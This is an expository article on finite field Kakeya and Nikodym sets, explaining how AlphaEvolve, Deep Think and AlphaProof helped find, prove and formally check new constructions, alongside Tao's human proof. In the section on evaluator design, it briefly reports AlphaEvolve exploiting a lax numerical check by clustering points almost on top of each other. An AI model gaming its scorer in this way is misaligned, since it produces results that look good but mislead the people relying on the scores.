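# AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof on finite field Kakeya and Nikodym sets

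## What are Kakeya and Nikodym sets, and what was known before 2025?

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found new small Kakeya and Nikodym sets. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. The reasoning system Gemini Deep Think then proved a formula for the size of one family of Kakeya sets, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated that proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Nikodym runs led Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, to a new theorem with a human proof.

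Finite field Kakeya and Nikodym sets belong to finite geometry, where space has finitely many points and the size of a set is the number of points in it. Their definitions require only remainders and school algebra.

### Lines over a finite field

A finite field is a finite system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0). One example is the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2. Since 2 · 3 = 1, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 3, and since 4 · 4 = 1, dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 4. Every prime p gives a field F_p in this way. There is also a finite field F_q with q elements for every prime power q, such as 9 or 25, but when q is not prime, its arithmetic is not simply arithmetic modulo q. The prime of which q is a power is called the characteristic of the field,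 so F_9 has characteristic 3 and F_25 has characteristic 5.

A point of F_q^d is a list of d elements of F_q, so the space has q^d points. A line consists of the q points a + tv, where a is a point, v is a nonzero vector and t runs through F_q. Rescaling v does not change the line, so a direction is a nonzero vector up to rescaling, and there are (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) of them. The plane over F_5 has 25 points and 24/4 = 6 directions. Lines there wrap around the edges, so the line through (4,0) in direction (1,1) consists of (4,0), (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4). Two lines in the plane with different directions still meet in exactly one point.

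A Kakeya set is a set of points in F_q^d that contains a line in every direction. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of F_q^d lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, calls a line with one point removed a punctured line. The whole space is both a Kakeya set and a Nikodym set, so the problem is to find the smallest set of each kind.

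Exact minimum sizes are mostly unknown, so most results are approximate formulas for fixed d and growing q. In these formulas, O(q) means an error of at most a constant times q, where the constant may depend on d but not on q, and o(q²) means an error whose ratio to q² shrinks to zero. For example, 3q + 7 is O(q), and q^(3/2) is o(q²). If a set in the plane has size q²/2 + q − 1/2, the leading term q²/2 shows that it takes up about half of the plane when q is large, and the lower-order terms are corrections.

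### A Kakeya set with 17 points

The quadratic residues modulo 5, counting 0, form the set S = {0, 1, 4}. Another set consists of all points (y,z) of the plane over F_5 for which y + z² lies in S, together with the whole line z = 0. Its rows z = 1 and z = 4 contain the points with y = 0, 3, 4, its rows z = 2 and z = 3 contain those with y = 0, 1, 2, and its row z = 0 is full. This set therefore has 4 · 3 + 5 = 17 of the plane's 25 points.

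The added row takes care of the direction (1,0). Every other direction has the form (m,1), and a line in that direction consists of points (b + mt, t). Along it,

y + z² = t² + mt + b = (t + m/2)² + (b − m²/4).

If b = m²/4, the last bracket is zero and the remaining expression is a square for every t, so the entire line lies in the set.

| Direction | Line, for t = 0, …, 4 | y + z² along the line |
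|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (t, 0) | not needed: the full row z = 0 |
| (0,1) | (0, t) | t² |
| (1,1) | (4 + t, t) | (t + 3)² |
| (2,1) | (1 + 2t, t) | (t + 1)² |
| (3,1) | (1 + 3t, t) | (t + 4)² |
| (4,1) | (4 + 4t, t) | (t + 2)² |

No Kakeya set in this plane has fewer than 17 points. A simple count shows that it needs at least 15, since the first of the six lines has 5 points, the second meets it once and so adds at least 4, the third adds at least 3, and so on. For general q, the same count gives q(q+1)/2. This is the minimum when q is even, but Blokhuis and Mazzocca proved that odd q requires at least (q − 1)/2 more points, a result described in Bukh and Chao (2021), *Sharp Density Bounds on the Finite Field Kakeya Problem*. For q = 5, the minimum is therefore 15 + 2 = 17.

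The same construction works for any odd prime p. There are (p+1)/2 quadratic residues, so it gives p(p+1)/2 points, plus the (p − 1)/2 that complete the row z = 0. This total is again the minimum. For p = 5, the 17 points are also a slice of the three-dimensional set that AlphaEvolve found.

### How small a Kakeya set can be

Thomas Wolff posed the finite-field Kakeya problem in 1999 as a model of the older Kakeya conjecture in ordinary space. The older conjecture is that a compact set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have full dimension, even though its volume can be zero. Zahl (2025) reviews work on it in *A Survey of the Kakeya conjecture, 2000-2025*. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the conjecture in three dimensions in *Volume estimates for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture* (2025). OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture,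 a statement about waves, implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Xiangyu Wang (2026) sets out the chain of implications in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*.

Over a finite field, the corresponding question was whether a Kakeya set must fill a fixed fraction of the space, however large q becomes. Before 2008, the best lower bound for general d was of order q^(4d/7), a share of q^d that shrinks to zero as q grows. Dvir (2008) proved in *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields* that every Kakeya set has at least C_d · q^d points, where C_d > 0 depends only on the dimension d.

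The proof uses the fact that a polynomial in d variables of degree at most q − 1 has at least q^d/d! coefficients. If a Kakeya set K had fewer points than there are coefficients, some nonzero P of this form would vanish on all of K, since each point imposes one linear equation on the coefficients. For any direction v, K contains a line a + tv. Along this line, P becomes a polynomial in t with q zeros but degree at most q − 1, so it is identically zero. In particular, its top coefficient is zero, and this coefficient is the value at v of the highest-degree part of P. The highest-degree part therefore vanishes in every direction, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree below q. Dvir's first version used a slightly different polynomial and reached only q^(d−1), or q^(d−ε) by using products of Kakeya sets. Noga Alon and Tao pointed out the change that gives q^d.

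What was left was the constant. In the plane the argument gives q(q+1)/2, nearly the exact answer, but in three dimensions it gives about q³/6, while the best construction had about q³/4 points. In general there were Kakeya sets of size about q^d/2^(d−1), and a later refinement by Dvir, Kopparty, Saraf and Sudan brought the lower bound to within a factor of two of that. Bukh and Chao removed the factor of two. They proved that every Kakeya set in F_q^d has at least

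q^d / (2 − 1/q)^(d−1)

points.

Bukh and Chao's warm-up argument for three dimensions shows where the denominator 4 comes from. They require both P and its first derivatives to vanish on K. This imposes four linear equations per point instead of one, but each line in K now gives q double zeros, so P may have degree up to 2q − 1. If the degree in each of two of the variables is kept below q, such polynomials have q³ + q² coefficients. If 4|K| were less than q³ + q², a nonzero P would exist, and the argument about the highest-degree part would again give a contradiction. So |K| is at least (q³ + q²)/4. For higher dimensions, they let the order of vanishing grow without limit and choose the conditions at each point according to the lines of K that pass through it.

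They also tightened the construction. For odd q there is a Kakeya set of size

(q^d / 2^(d−1)) · (1 + (d + 1 − 2^(2−d))/q + O(1/q²)).

The construction follows the pattern of the 17 points. In d dimensions, take the points (y₁, …, y_(d−1), z) for which every yᵢ + z² is a square. This set has q · ((q+1)/2)^(d−1) points, and completing the square in each coordinate shows that it contains a line in every direction except the horizontal ones, those with no z-component. Adding a Kakeya set of one dimension less in a horizontal slice covers the missing directions. Bukh and Chao shift this smaller set at random, so that on average part of it overlaps the points already there. In three dimensions, the main part has q³/4 + q²/2 + q/4 points. The added planar set has about q²/2 points, of which about a quarter overlap, so it contributes about 3q²/8, and the total is q³/4 + 7q²/8 + O(q).

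The lower bound in three dimensions, expanded in the same way, is q³/4 + q²/4 + O(q). The leading term was therefore settled four years before AlphaEvolve ran, as it was in every other dimension, and only the lower-order terms could still improve. For q = 101, the space has 1,030,301 points, the lower bound is about 260,100, and the construction above gives about 266,600, so a set that matched the lower bound would be less than 3 percent smaller.

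### Nikodym sets and the points one can delete

Nikodym sets are named after a set that Otto Nikodym built in the unit square in 1927. It has area zero, yet every point outside it lies on a line that otherwise stays inside it. Over finite fields, Nikodym sets are expected to be much larger. *Finite field Kakeya and Nikodym sets in three dimensions* (Lund, Saraf and Wolf, 2016) states the main conjecture, that a Nikodym set in F_q^d has at least q^d − o(q^d) points, almost the whole space. The natural way to measure progress is therefore to count how many points one can delete from the full space while leaving a Nikodym set. Each deleted point must be the only deleted point on some line, and each remaining point must lie on a line with no deleted points.

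A short counting argument shows why only a few points can be deleted from the plane to leave a Nikodym set. Suppose k points are missing. Through each missing point there is a line that avoids all the others. Call it an incidence when a missing point lies on one of these k lines, so there are exactly k incidences. Since each line contains 1/q of the plane's points, k random points and k random lines would have about k²/q incidences. By a standard estimate in finite geometry, the true count differs from this average by at most √q · k. So k²/q − k is at most about √q · k, and k is at most about q^(3/2) + q. Lund and colleagues sharpened the bound to q^(3/2) + 1, so a Nikodym set in the plane has at least q² − q^(3/2) − 1 points. For q = 25, at most 126 of the 625 points can be deleted.

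When q is a perfect square, known constructions come close to this limit, with q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) points. They rely on √q being a whole number, which is never true when q is prime, and Tao sees no obvious way to adapt them to that case.

In higher dimensions the lower bounds are much weaker. *On the size of Nikodym sets in finite fields* (Li, 2008) applied Dvir's method to Nikodym sets. A polynomial of degree at most q − 2 that vanishes on the set has q − 1 zeros on the punctured line through any missing point, so it also vanishes at that point, and hence everywhere. This shows that the set contains at least a positive fraction of the space, but the bound is far below the size of the whole space. Lower bounds for Kakeya sets also give lower bounds for Nikodym sets. If one point "at infinity" is added to the space for each direction, the Nikodym property at that point gives a line in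 that direction. The smallest Nikodym set therefore has at most 2q^(d−1) fewer points than the smallest Kakeya set, but the resulting lower bound is still only about q^d/2^(d−1).

Lund and colleagues gave the first proof, valid for all large q, that the two problems differ in three dimensions. A Nikodym set there has at least (0.38 − o(1))q³ points, while the smallest Kakeya sets have about 0.25q³. Guo, Kopparty and Sudan had proved the full conjecture in every dimension, but only for fields whose characteristic stays bounded as q grows, such as the fields with 3, 9, 27, … elements. Their result does not cover prime q, where the characteristic is q itself.

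The product of two Nikodym sets is also a Nikodym set, so when q is a perfect square, the good planar examples yield sets in F_q^d that miss about ⌊d/2⌋ · q^(d−1/2) points, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This construction was not available for prime q and d ≥ 3. In three dimensions, the proved lower bound still allowed a Nikodym set to miss 62 percent of the space. Tao describes finding non-trivial constructions in this range as an open question, which the AlphaEvolve runs explored and Tao's theorem partly answers.

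## How did three AI systems find, prove and check a new three-dimensional Kakeya set?

AlphaEvolve searches for programs that build point sets rather than for the point sets directly. A run keeps a population of these programs, and in each round a language model alters some of the better ones. The model also receives any advice the user has written. An evaluator, which is ordinary code that the user typically supplies, scores the programs. Many of the model's changes are useless, and low scores eliminate them. According to Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), the few that remain let the search escape a dead end and reach a new kind of solution.

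Searching for programs helps because good mathematical objects often have short descriptions. A Kakeya set in F_101³ has more than 260,000 points, and a search that added or removed one point at a time would be unlikely to find an algebraic pattern among them. If the points satisfy an equation, a few lines of code can define the whole set. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, also searched for programs, but it evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples.

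For most of their 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in search mode, in which each program searches for one good object of a fixed size within a time limit. For Kakeya sets they wanted a rule that works for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode, in which one program must build a set for every field size. The evaluator runs the program on many large primes and scores it by the average normalized size of the results, so having stored a good set for p = 13 doesn't help it at p = 101. They also showed AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small parameter values, because they had found that showing it less data produced programs that generalized better.

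The evaluator must be designed carefully, because AlphaEvolve is very good at exploiting its weaknesses. On another geometry problem, the evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many points in almost the same spot. Finite field arithmetic avoids this problem because it involves no rounding. A program can verify a Kakeya set in F_p³ by checking for a full line in each of the p² + p + 1 directions.

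People did most of their work before and after the AlphaEvolve run. For many of the 67 problems, Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) contains the prompt, the verification code and the initial program used to launch the experiment. The researchers took up to a few hours on average to prepare a problem. After the run, they picked out promising constructions, gave them to Deep Think, checked its answers and decided when to use AlphaProof.

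### The set and its lines

In the plane, AlphaEvolve found the known optimal construction from quadratic residues, the one that gives 17 points for p = 5. In three dimensions it found several new constructions. One of them works for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Let S be the set of squares in F_p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The set consists of

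- all points (x, (q₁ + q₂)/2 − x² − g, (q₁ − q₂)/2) with x in F_p and q₁, q₂ in S,
- all points (0, y, z) with y + z² in S,
- all points (0, y, 0).

The last two parts together are the planar set, placed in the slice x = 0. The first part, which contains most of the points, becomes easier to read after solving for q₁ and q₂. A point (x, y, z) belongs to it exactly when

y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g

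are both squares.

Any direction that is not parallel to the slice x = 0 has the form (1, m, n) after rescaling, and a line in that direction consists of the points (t, b + mt, c + nt). Along this line, the two expressions become

t² + (m + n)t + (b + c + g) and t² + (m − n)t + (b − c + g).

The starting point (0, b, c) is still free. Choosing b = (m² + n²)/4 − g and c = mn/2 makes the two constants equal to (m + n)²/4 and (m − n)²/4, so that the expressions turn into

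(t + (m + n)/2)² and (t + (m − n)/2)².

Both are squares for every t, so the first part of the set contains the entire line. For example, for p = 5 and direction (1, 1, 2), the recipe gives b = 4 and c = 1, and the line consists of (0,4,1), (1,0,3), (2,1,0), (3,2,2) and (4,3,4). The planar set covers the remaining directions, which are parallel to the slice x = 0.

This argument works for any value of g, because b can absorb it. The value of g affects only the number of points. With p = 5, the recipe gives a Kakeya set of 55 points when g = 0 and 53 points when g = 1.

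### Deep Think's formula and a direct count

Deep Think writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An advanced version of it had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The researchers gave it AlphaEvolve's program and asked for an explicit formula for the size of the sets. It returned a proof and the formula

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

Georgiev and colleagues then compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes, partly because AlphaEvolve had produced so many promising sets that checking them all by hand would have been tedious. The comparison is good at catching a wrong formula, because an incorrect polynomial of degree three is unlikely to match the true size at every prime tested. It is a weaker test of the proof, which could contain a gap and still end in the right formula, so they took a match as grounds for only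 "some confidence".

A direct count confirms the formula, though Deep Think may have proved it differently. Since S has (p + 1)/2 elements and each pair (q₁, q₂) gives a different point, each of the p − 1 slices with x ≠ 0 contains ((p + 1)/2)² points.

The slice x = 0 takes more work because the three parts overlap there. The first part again has ((p + 1)/2)² points in it, and the second has p(p + 1)/2. To find how many they share, write q₁ = r² and q₂ = s². Since 4g = p − 1, which is −1 modulo p, the constant −g equals 1/4 in F_p. For a point of the first part, this gives

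y + z² = (r² + s²)/2 + 1/4 + (r² − s²)²/4 = ((r + s)² + 1)((r − s)² + 1)/4.

The right-hand side factors only for the special value of g, because any other value leaves an extra constant.

Now let u = r + s and v = r − s. The point lies in both parts when (u² + 1)(v² + 1) is a square, so the next step is to find how often u² + 1 is a square. The equation w² = u² + 1 is the same as (w − u)(w + u) = 1, and it has p − 1 solutions, one for each nonzero value of w − u. Because p leaves remainder 1 modulo 4, −1 is a square, and u² + 1 is zero for exactly two values of u. These account for two of the solutions. The other p − 3 come in pairs ±w. As u runs through F_p, u² + 1 is therefore

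- zero for 2 values of u,
- a nonzero square for (p − 3)/2 values,
- a nonsquare for (p − 1)/2 values.

A product of two nonzero elements is a square when both are squares or both are nonsquares, and the product is also a square, namely 0, when either factor is zero. The number of suitable pairs (u, v) is then

((p − 3)/2)² + ((p − 1)/2)² + (4p − 4) = (p² + 4p − 3)/2.

Each pair (u, v) corresponds to one pair (r, s), but several pairs (r, s) can give the same point, since r and −r have the same square. If r or s is 0, the two factors are equal, so their product is a square. There are 2p − 1 such pairs (r, s), and they give p different points. The other (p² − 1)/2 pairs give each point four times, once for each choice of signs. The first two parts therefore share (p² − 1)/8 + p points.

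The second part already contains the points (0, y, 0) with y in S, which leaves the (p − 1)/2 points on that line where y is a nonsquare. Such a point is in the first part if 4y = v² + 1 for some v. By the list above, v² + 1 is a nonsquare for (p − 1)/2 values of v. These come in pairs ±v that give the same y, so the first part contains (p − 1)/4 of the remaining points. Including the whole line adds the other (p − 1)/4.

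Altogether the slice x = 0 has

((p + 1)/2)² + p(p + 1)/2 − (p² − 1)/8 − p + (p − 1)/4 = (5p² + 2p + 1)/8

points. The other slices contribute (p − 1)(p + 1)²/4, which equals (2p³ + 2p² − 2p − 2)/8. In the sum the terms in p cancel, and the total is (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8, as Deep Think's formula requires.

For p = 5, the four slices with x ≠ 0 have 9 points each, or 36 together. The slice x = 0 has 9 + 15 − 8 + 1 = 17 points. All nine points of the first part lie in the planar set here, so this slice is exactly the 17-point set. The whole Kakeya set has 53 of the 125 points in the space, and Bukh and Chao proved a lower bound of 39.

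### How much smaller the set is

The earlier record had size p³/4 + 7p²/8 + O(p), so AlphaEvolve's set matches its first two terms and improves only the third. Changing coordinates from y and z to y + z + g and y − z + g turns the first part of AlphaEvolve's set into the main part of the older set. Both constructions then add a planar Kakeya set in one slice, and any reduction in size has to come from making the planar set overlap the main part as much as possible.

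With the smallest possible planar set, the random shifts of Bukh and Chao give an average size of

p³/4 + 7p²/8 + 3p/4 − 1 + 1/(8p²).

At least one shift gives a set no larger than the average, so for p = 5, where the average is 55.88, their argument guarantees a set with at most 55 points. AlphaEvolve's construction puts the planar set in a specific position and has roughly 3p/4 fewer points than the average.

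| p | Points in the space | Lower bound | AlphaEvolve's set | Average over random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 39 | 53 | 55.9 |
| 13 | 2,197 | 595 | 697 | 705.9 |
| 101 | 1,030,301 | 260,145 | 266,501 | 266,575.9 |

At p = 101, the new set is about 75 points smaller than the old one, a reduction of 0.03 percent. Tao wrote in his blog post that the new construction "very slightly beat" the old one.

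### From Deep Think's proof to Lean

To verify the result, the researchers used AlphaProof to translate Deep Think's proof into Lean. A Lean proof is built from tactics, small programs that each change the list of statements still to prove. Together, the tactics produce a complete record of the argument, which Lean's core, the kernel, checks step by step. Proofs can use mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already formalized in Lean.

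AlphaProof looks for a sequence of tactics that completes the proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a 3-billion-parameter neural network reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. If a tactic splits the problem into several cases, the search has to prove all of them.

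The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written mathlib proofs. It then trained on some 80 million formal problems, which a Gemini-based model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, using Lean's checks as feedback. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof can also generate variants and train on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

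The Kakeya proof suited AlphaProof because it was long but elementary. Georgiev and colleagues describe the arguments as inclusion-exclusion computations, which add the sizes of overlapping sets and correct for the elements they share. The count above is one of these and needs little beyond squares modulo p, a factorization and a division into cases. AlphaProof could complete the translation only if mathlib already contained every ingredient of a proof. That ruled out the four-dimensional construction, whose size Deep Think estimated using elliptic curves.

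A Lean proof guarantees only the theorem as written in Lean. People still have to check that this formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, and mistakes do occur. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that the formal versions of two problems of Paul Erdős used an unintended sense of "density", which was discovered when an AI agent proved them. For the Kakeya set, the formal statement has to capture the definition of the set and the claim about its lines or its size, but both are short and involve only finite objects.

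Lean users discussed the proof in Ivan Eric's 2025 thread *AlphaEvolve* on the Lean community's chat server. Robin Carlier noted its inconsistent spacing. Kim Morrison, who had skimmed the file without running it, thought many steps looked redundant and wondered how much shorter a human-written or cleaned-up version would be. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, joked about an apparently pointless induction on π. He explained that, as he understood it, the Lean file was meant to make sure the argument was correct, not to explain it to human readers, so nobody had tidied it.

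AlphaProof's training encourages short proofs, since it loses a point for every tactic it uses. But when a proof splits into cases, only the longest branch counts towards the penalty, so superfluous steps in the shorter branches go unpenalized. These steps hardly matter if the proof is only meant to make sure the result is true, because the kernel checks them along with the necessary ones, but they matter more to anyone who wants to learn from the proof or add it to mathlib.

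AI systems have since produced much larger formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs in dimensions 8 and 24. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced AlphaProof Nexus, in which language models write Lean proofs, revise them using the error messages, and can call AlphaProof as a tool. It proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A simpler agent without AlphaProof also solved all nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof by itself solved none.

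## What did AI contribute to the new Nikodym sets?

AlphaEvolve supplied an example made of algebraic surfaces, and Deep Think worked out roughly how good a result such examples could give. Tao then turned the idea into a different construction that he could prove correct. No AI system produced this final Nikodym construction in three or more dimensions, or its proof. Georgiev and colleagues describe the process as a back-and-forth between the AI systems and themselves.

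### Eight surfaces and a heuristic

For prime q and d = 3, AlphaEvolve deleted all points (x, y, xⁱ·y) with x and y nonzero, where i is a nonzero integer from −4 to 4. Each value of i gives a surface with (q − 1)² points. The surfaces for two different values i and j meet only where x^(i−j) = 1, which holds for at most eight values of x, so the overlaps are small and the deletion removes about 8q² points. AlphaEvolve's numerical results suggested that the remaining points, about q³ − 8q² of them, form a Nikodym set.

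Deep Think replaced the 4 by a parameter that could grow with q and estimated how many surfaces one could delete. Along a line, the equation of a surface of degree D becomes a polynomial of degree D in one variable, and the line misses the surface when this polynomial has no root in F_q. For a typical polynomial, the probability of having no root is about the same as the probability that a random permutation of D objects leaves none of them in place, which is

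1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − … ± 1/D!.

This equals 1/2 for D = 2, 1/3 for D = 3 and 3/8 for D = 4, and converges to 1/e, or about 0.368, as D grows. AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces have degrees 2 to 5, two of each degree, so by this estimate a line misses all eight with probability about 1/1,900. For q = 101, each point lies on 10,303 lines, and about five of them should miss every surface. The number of lines through a point grows like q², so larger fields allow more surfaces.

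Deep Think took the probability that a line misses one surface to be its limiting value, 1/e. If the surfaces behave independently, a line misses k of them with probability e^(−k). Each point should then have a line through it that misses all k surfaces as long as e^k stays well below q², so k can be nearly 2 log q (natural logarithm). Since each surface has about q² points, this suggested a Nikodym set missing about 2q² log q points.

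The argument was not a proof, a caveat included in Deep Think's output. It treats the surfaces as typical and independent, but the standard theorems for counting roots and points on surfaces have error terms too large to justify this. Georgiev and colleagues report that Deep Think had difficulty analysing AlphaEvolve's surfaces, and that they made progress by simplifying the approach by hand.

### Deleting points at random

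When people examined Deep Think's argument, they saw that they could get the same number without any surfaces. Fix a small ε > 0 and delete each point of F_q^d independently with probability (d − 1 − ε) · log q / q. This removes about (d − 1 − ε) · q^(d−1) log q points. A punctured line has q − 1 points, and the probability that all of them survive is about

(1 − (d − 1 − ε) · log q / q)^(q−1) ≈ q^(−(d−1−ε)).

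Each point lies on about q^(d−1) lines, so on average about q^ε of its punctured lines survive. These punctured lines have no points in common, which makes their survival independent, and the probability that none survives is at most about exp(−q^ε). There are q^d points to consider, but q^d · exp(−q^ε) still tends to zero as q grows. For large q, some choice of deleted points therefore leaves a Nikodym set. Letting ε shrink gives a set of size

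q^d − (d − 1 + o(1)) · q^(d−1) log q.

For d = 3, the deletion removes about 2q² log q points, as Deep Think had predicted. In the leading terms, this exceeds AlphaEvolve's 8q² once q is above about 55. Deep Think reconstructed most of this proof in a separate run, after a purely random construction was suggested to it.

At this stage, the surfaces had no advantage over random deletion for large q. They had led people to the calculation, but a mathematician who started with random sets could have done it without them.

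### Why quadratic surfaces looked better

The permutation formula gives a probability of 1/2 that a line misses a surface of degree D = 2, and a probability between 1/3 and 3/8 for every higher degree. Surfaces of degree two were therefore the most promising, since a line is most likely to miss them. The quadratic formula gives the same probability for D = 2, because a quadratic polynomial has no root in F_q exactly when its discriminant is a nonsquare, and about half of all elements are nonsquares.

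With random quadratic surfaces, a line misses k of them with probability about 2^(−k), so k can be nearly (d − 1) · log q / log 2. This predicts that one can delete

((d − 1)/log 2) · q^(d−1) log q

points, 44 percent more than by random deletion. The prediction came from people, who also hoped that quadratic surfaces would be easier to analyse.

Deep Think failed to reproduce the prediction, but it found a flaw in the construction. A quadratic polynomial usually has either no roots or two, and rarely a single repeated root. A line through a point of a quadratic surface already has one root at that point, so it usually meets the surface again. For example, the line y = mx through the point (0,0) of the parabola y = x² meets the parabola again at (m, m²) whenever m is nonzero. But each deleted point needs a line on which it is the only deleted point. The lines that qualify are mainly tangent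 lines, which make up only about 1/q of the lines through the point. Deep Think proposed that the method could not be extended beyond two surfaces.

That conclusion was too pessimistic, but the obstacle was real. Tao reports that several attempts to make the quadratic heuristic precise, by the human authors and by Deep Think, failed.

### Tao's proof

Tao proved a bound between the random one and the predicted one. For odd q and d ≥ 3, there is a Nikodym set of size

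q^d − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1 + o(1)) · q^(d−1) log q.

The construction has four steps:

1. Delete k random quadratic surfaces, with k slightly below (d − 2) · log q / log 2.
2. Restore each deleted point with a small probability ε.
3. Delete each point of the resulting set with probability log q / q.
4. For each point that still has no suitable line, choose a line through it with few deleted points and restore those points.

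After the first step, a typical point outside the surfaces still has slightly more than q lines through it that miss every surface, because q^(d−1) · 2^(−k) is slightly more than q. The second step deals with Deep Think's obstacle. Most lines through a point on one of the surfaces meet that surface at one other point, which has probability ε of being restored. A fraction ε of the lines therefore become usable again, while only a fraction ε of the deleted points are restored.

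The third step is the earlier random deletion, with a lower probability. Each punctured line stays intact with probability about 1/q, so a point that had more than q usable lines very likely keeps one. Only about ε · q^(d−1) points need repair in the last step. An average line contains only O(log q) deleted points, so the repairs restore at most a constant times ε · q^(d−1) log q points in total.

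The coefficient comes from the first and third steps. The quadratic surfaces contribute (d − 2)/log 2, and the random deletion adds 1. The number of lines through a point, q^(d−1), can be treated as d − 1 factors of q. Each factor used on quadratic surfaces adds 1/log 2, or about 1.44, to the coefficient, while a factor used on random deletion adds only 1. Tao's proof uses every factor except the last on the surfaces.

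The last factor is harder to use because the proof has to control exceptional points. The repairs are small enough only if the proportion of exceptional points is below about ε/q. The Lang–Weil theorem, a standard estimate for the number of points on a surface over a finite field, has a relative error of about 1/√q, which is too large. More advanced algebraic geometry might have reduced the error, but the amount required seemed formidable to Tao, who found a way to avoid it.

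Will Sawin, a mathematician who read the work, gave a simpler argument for this part. A line in direction v through a point on none of the surfaces misses a given surface exactly when a certain quadratic expression in v, the discriminant, is a nonsquare. For a random surface, the values of this expression at any two different directions are independent, so the number of directions that miss all k surfaces has a variance no larger than about its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this number falls below half its mean is at most a constant divided by the mean. The mean has to exceed q to make this probability smaller than 1/q, which is why the proof keeps one factor of q in reserve.

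| Construction | Coefficient of q^(d−1) log q | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, proved | d − 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tao's theorem, proved | (d − 2)/log 2 + 1 | 2.44 | 3.89 |
| Quadratic surfaces, conjectured | (d − 1)/log 2 | 2.89 | 4.33 |

Sawin also suggested that a similar calculation with more than two directions at a time might reach the conjectured coefficient, although the independence eventually fails.

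AlphaEvolve suggested deleting surfaces. Deep Think supplied the probability estimate that pointed to degree two and identified the difficulty that the second step overcomes. The restored points and the final repairs did not come from any AI tool, but Tao calls the AI systems' explorations and heuristics instrumental in finding the proof.

### Sets of integers without square differences

In January 2026, Hunter, Pohoata and colleagues showed in *Large point-line matchings and small Nikodym sets* that one can delete far more points when q is prime. They credit the AlphaEvolve work and Tao's paper with highlighting the problem, but their method uses neither random deletion nor random quadratic surfaces.

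They begin with induced matchings. An induced matching is a collection of points, each paired with a line through it, such that no point lies on another point's line. The deleted points of a Nikodym set always form one, since each has a line through it that avoids all the others. The converse can fail, because a remaining point may have no line through it that avoids the deleted points.

Adding a dimension solves this problem. If M is the point set of a matching in the plane, the construction deletes from F_q³ every point (x, y, z) for which (x, y) lies in M. For a deleted point, the required line is its line from the matching, placed at height z. For a remaining point, it is the vertical line through that point, which contains no deleted points. A planar matching with |M| points therefore gives a three-dimensional Nikodym set missing q · |M| points.

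To build a large matching, Hunter and colleagues pair each point (x, y) with the line of points (x + ty, y + t). Along this line,

2(x + ty) − (y + t)² = (2x − y²) − t².

Moving along the line thus subtracts a square from 2x − y². Now let A be a set in which no two elements differ by a nonzero square, and let M consist of points for which 2x − y² lies in A. No point of M can lie on another point's line, because two elements of A would then differ by a nonzero square.

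For prime q, choosing A inside F_q doesn't help much. Half of the nonzero elements are squares, and the known sets without square differences have only about log q elements, which gives a matching of about q log q points. Ordinary integers are better because squares are rare among them. To use integers, Hunter and colleagues keep x below q/3 and y below √q/2, so that an equation that holds modulo q also holds over the integers. This leaves only about √q choices for y, but A can be much larger.

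A simple example of such a set consists of the numbers whose first, third, fifth and later odd-numbered base-5 digits, counting from the right, are all 0 or 2. The remaining digits are unrestricted. Below 25, these numbers are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20 and 22, and no two of them differ by 1, 4, 9 or 16. In general, the lowest digit in which two such numbers differ prevents their difference from being a square. The set has about N^0.715 elements up to N. Imre Ruzsa introduced this method in 1984, and a later version with 205 in place of 5 gives N^0.7334.

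The resulting planar matching has at least about √q · q^0.7334 = q^1.2334 points, so the extra dimension gives a Nikodym set that omits about q^2.2334 points for prime q. The paper's three-dimensional theorem gives a Nikodym set of size q³ − Ω(q^2.1167), where Ω(x) means at least a positive constant times x. The exponent in the theorem is lower because it covers every odd prime power q = p^t, with a constant that depends on t.

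Either exponent eventually improves on Tao's theorem and even on his conjectured bound, because any positive power of q outgrows log q. The advantage appears only in very large fields. If one ignores the constants, q^2.2334 overtakes 2.89 · q² log q when q reaches about 16 million.

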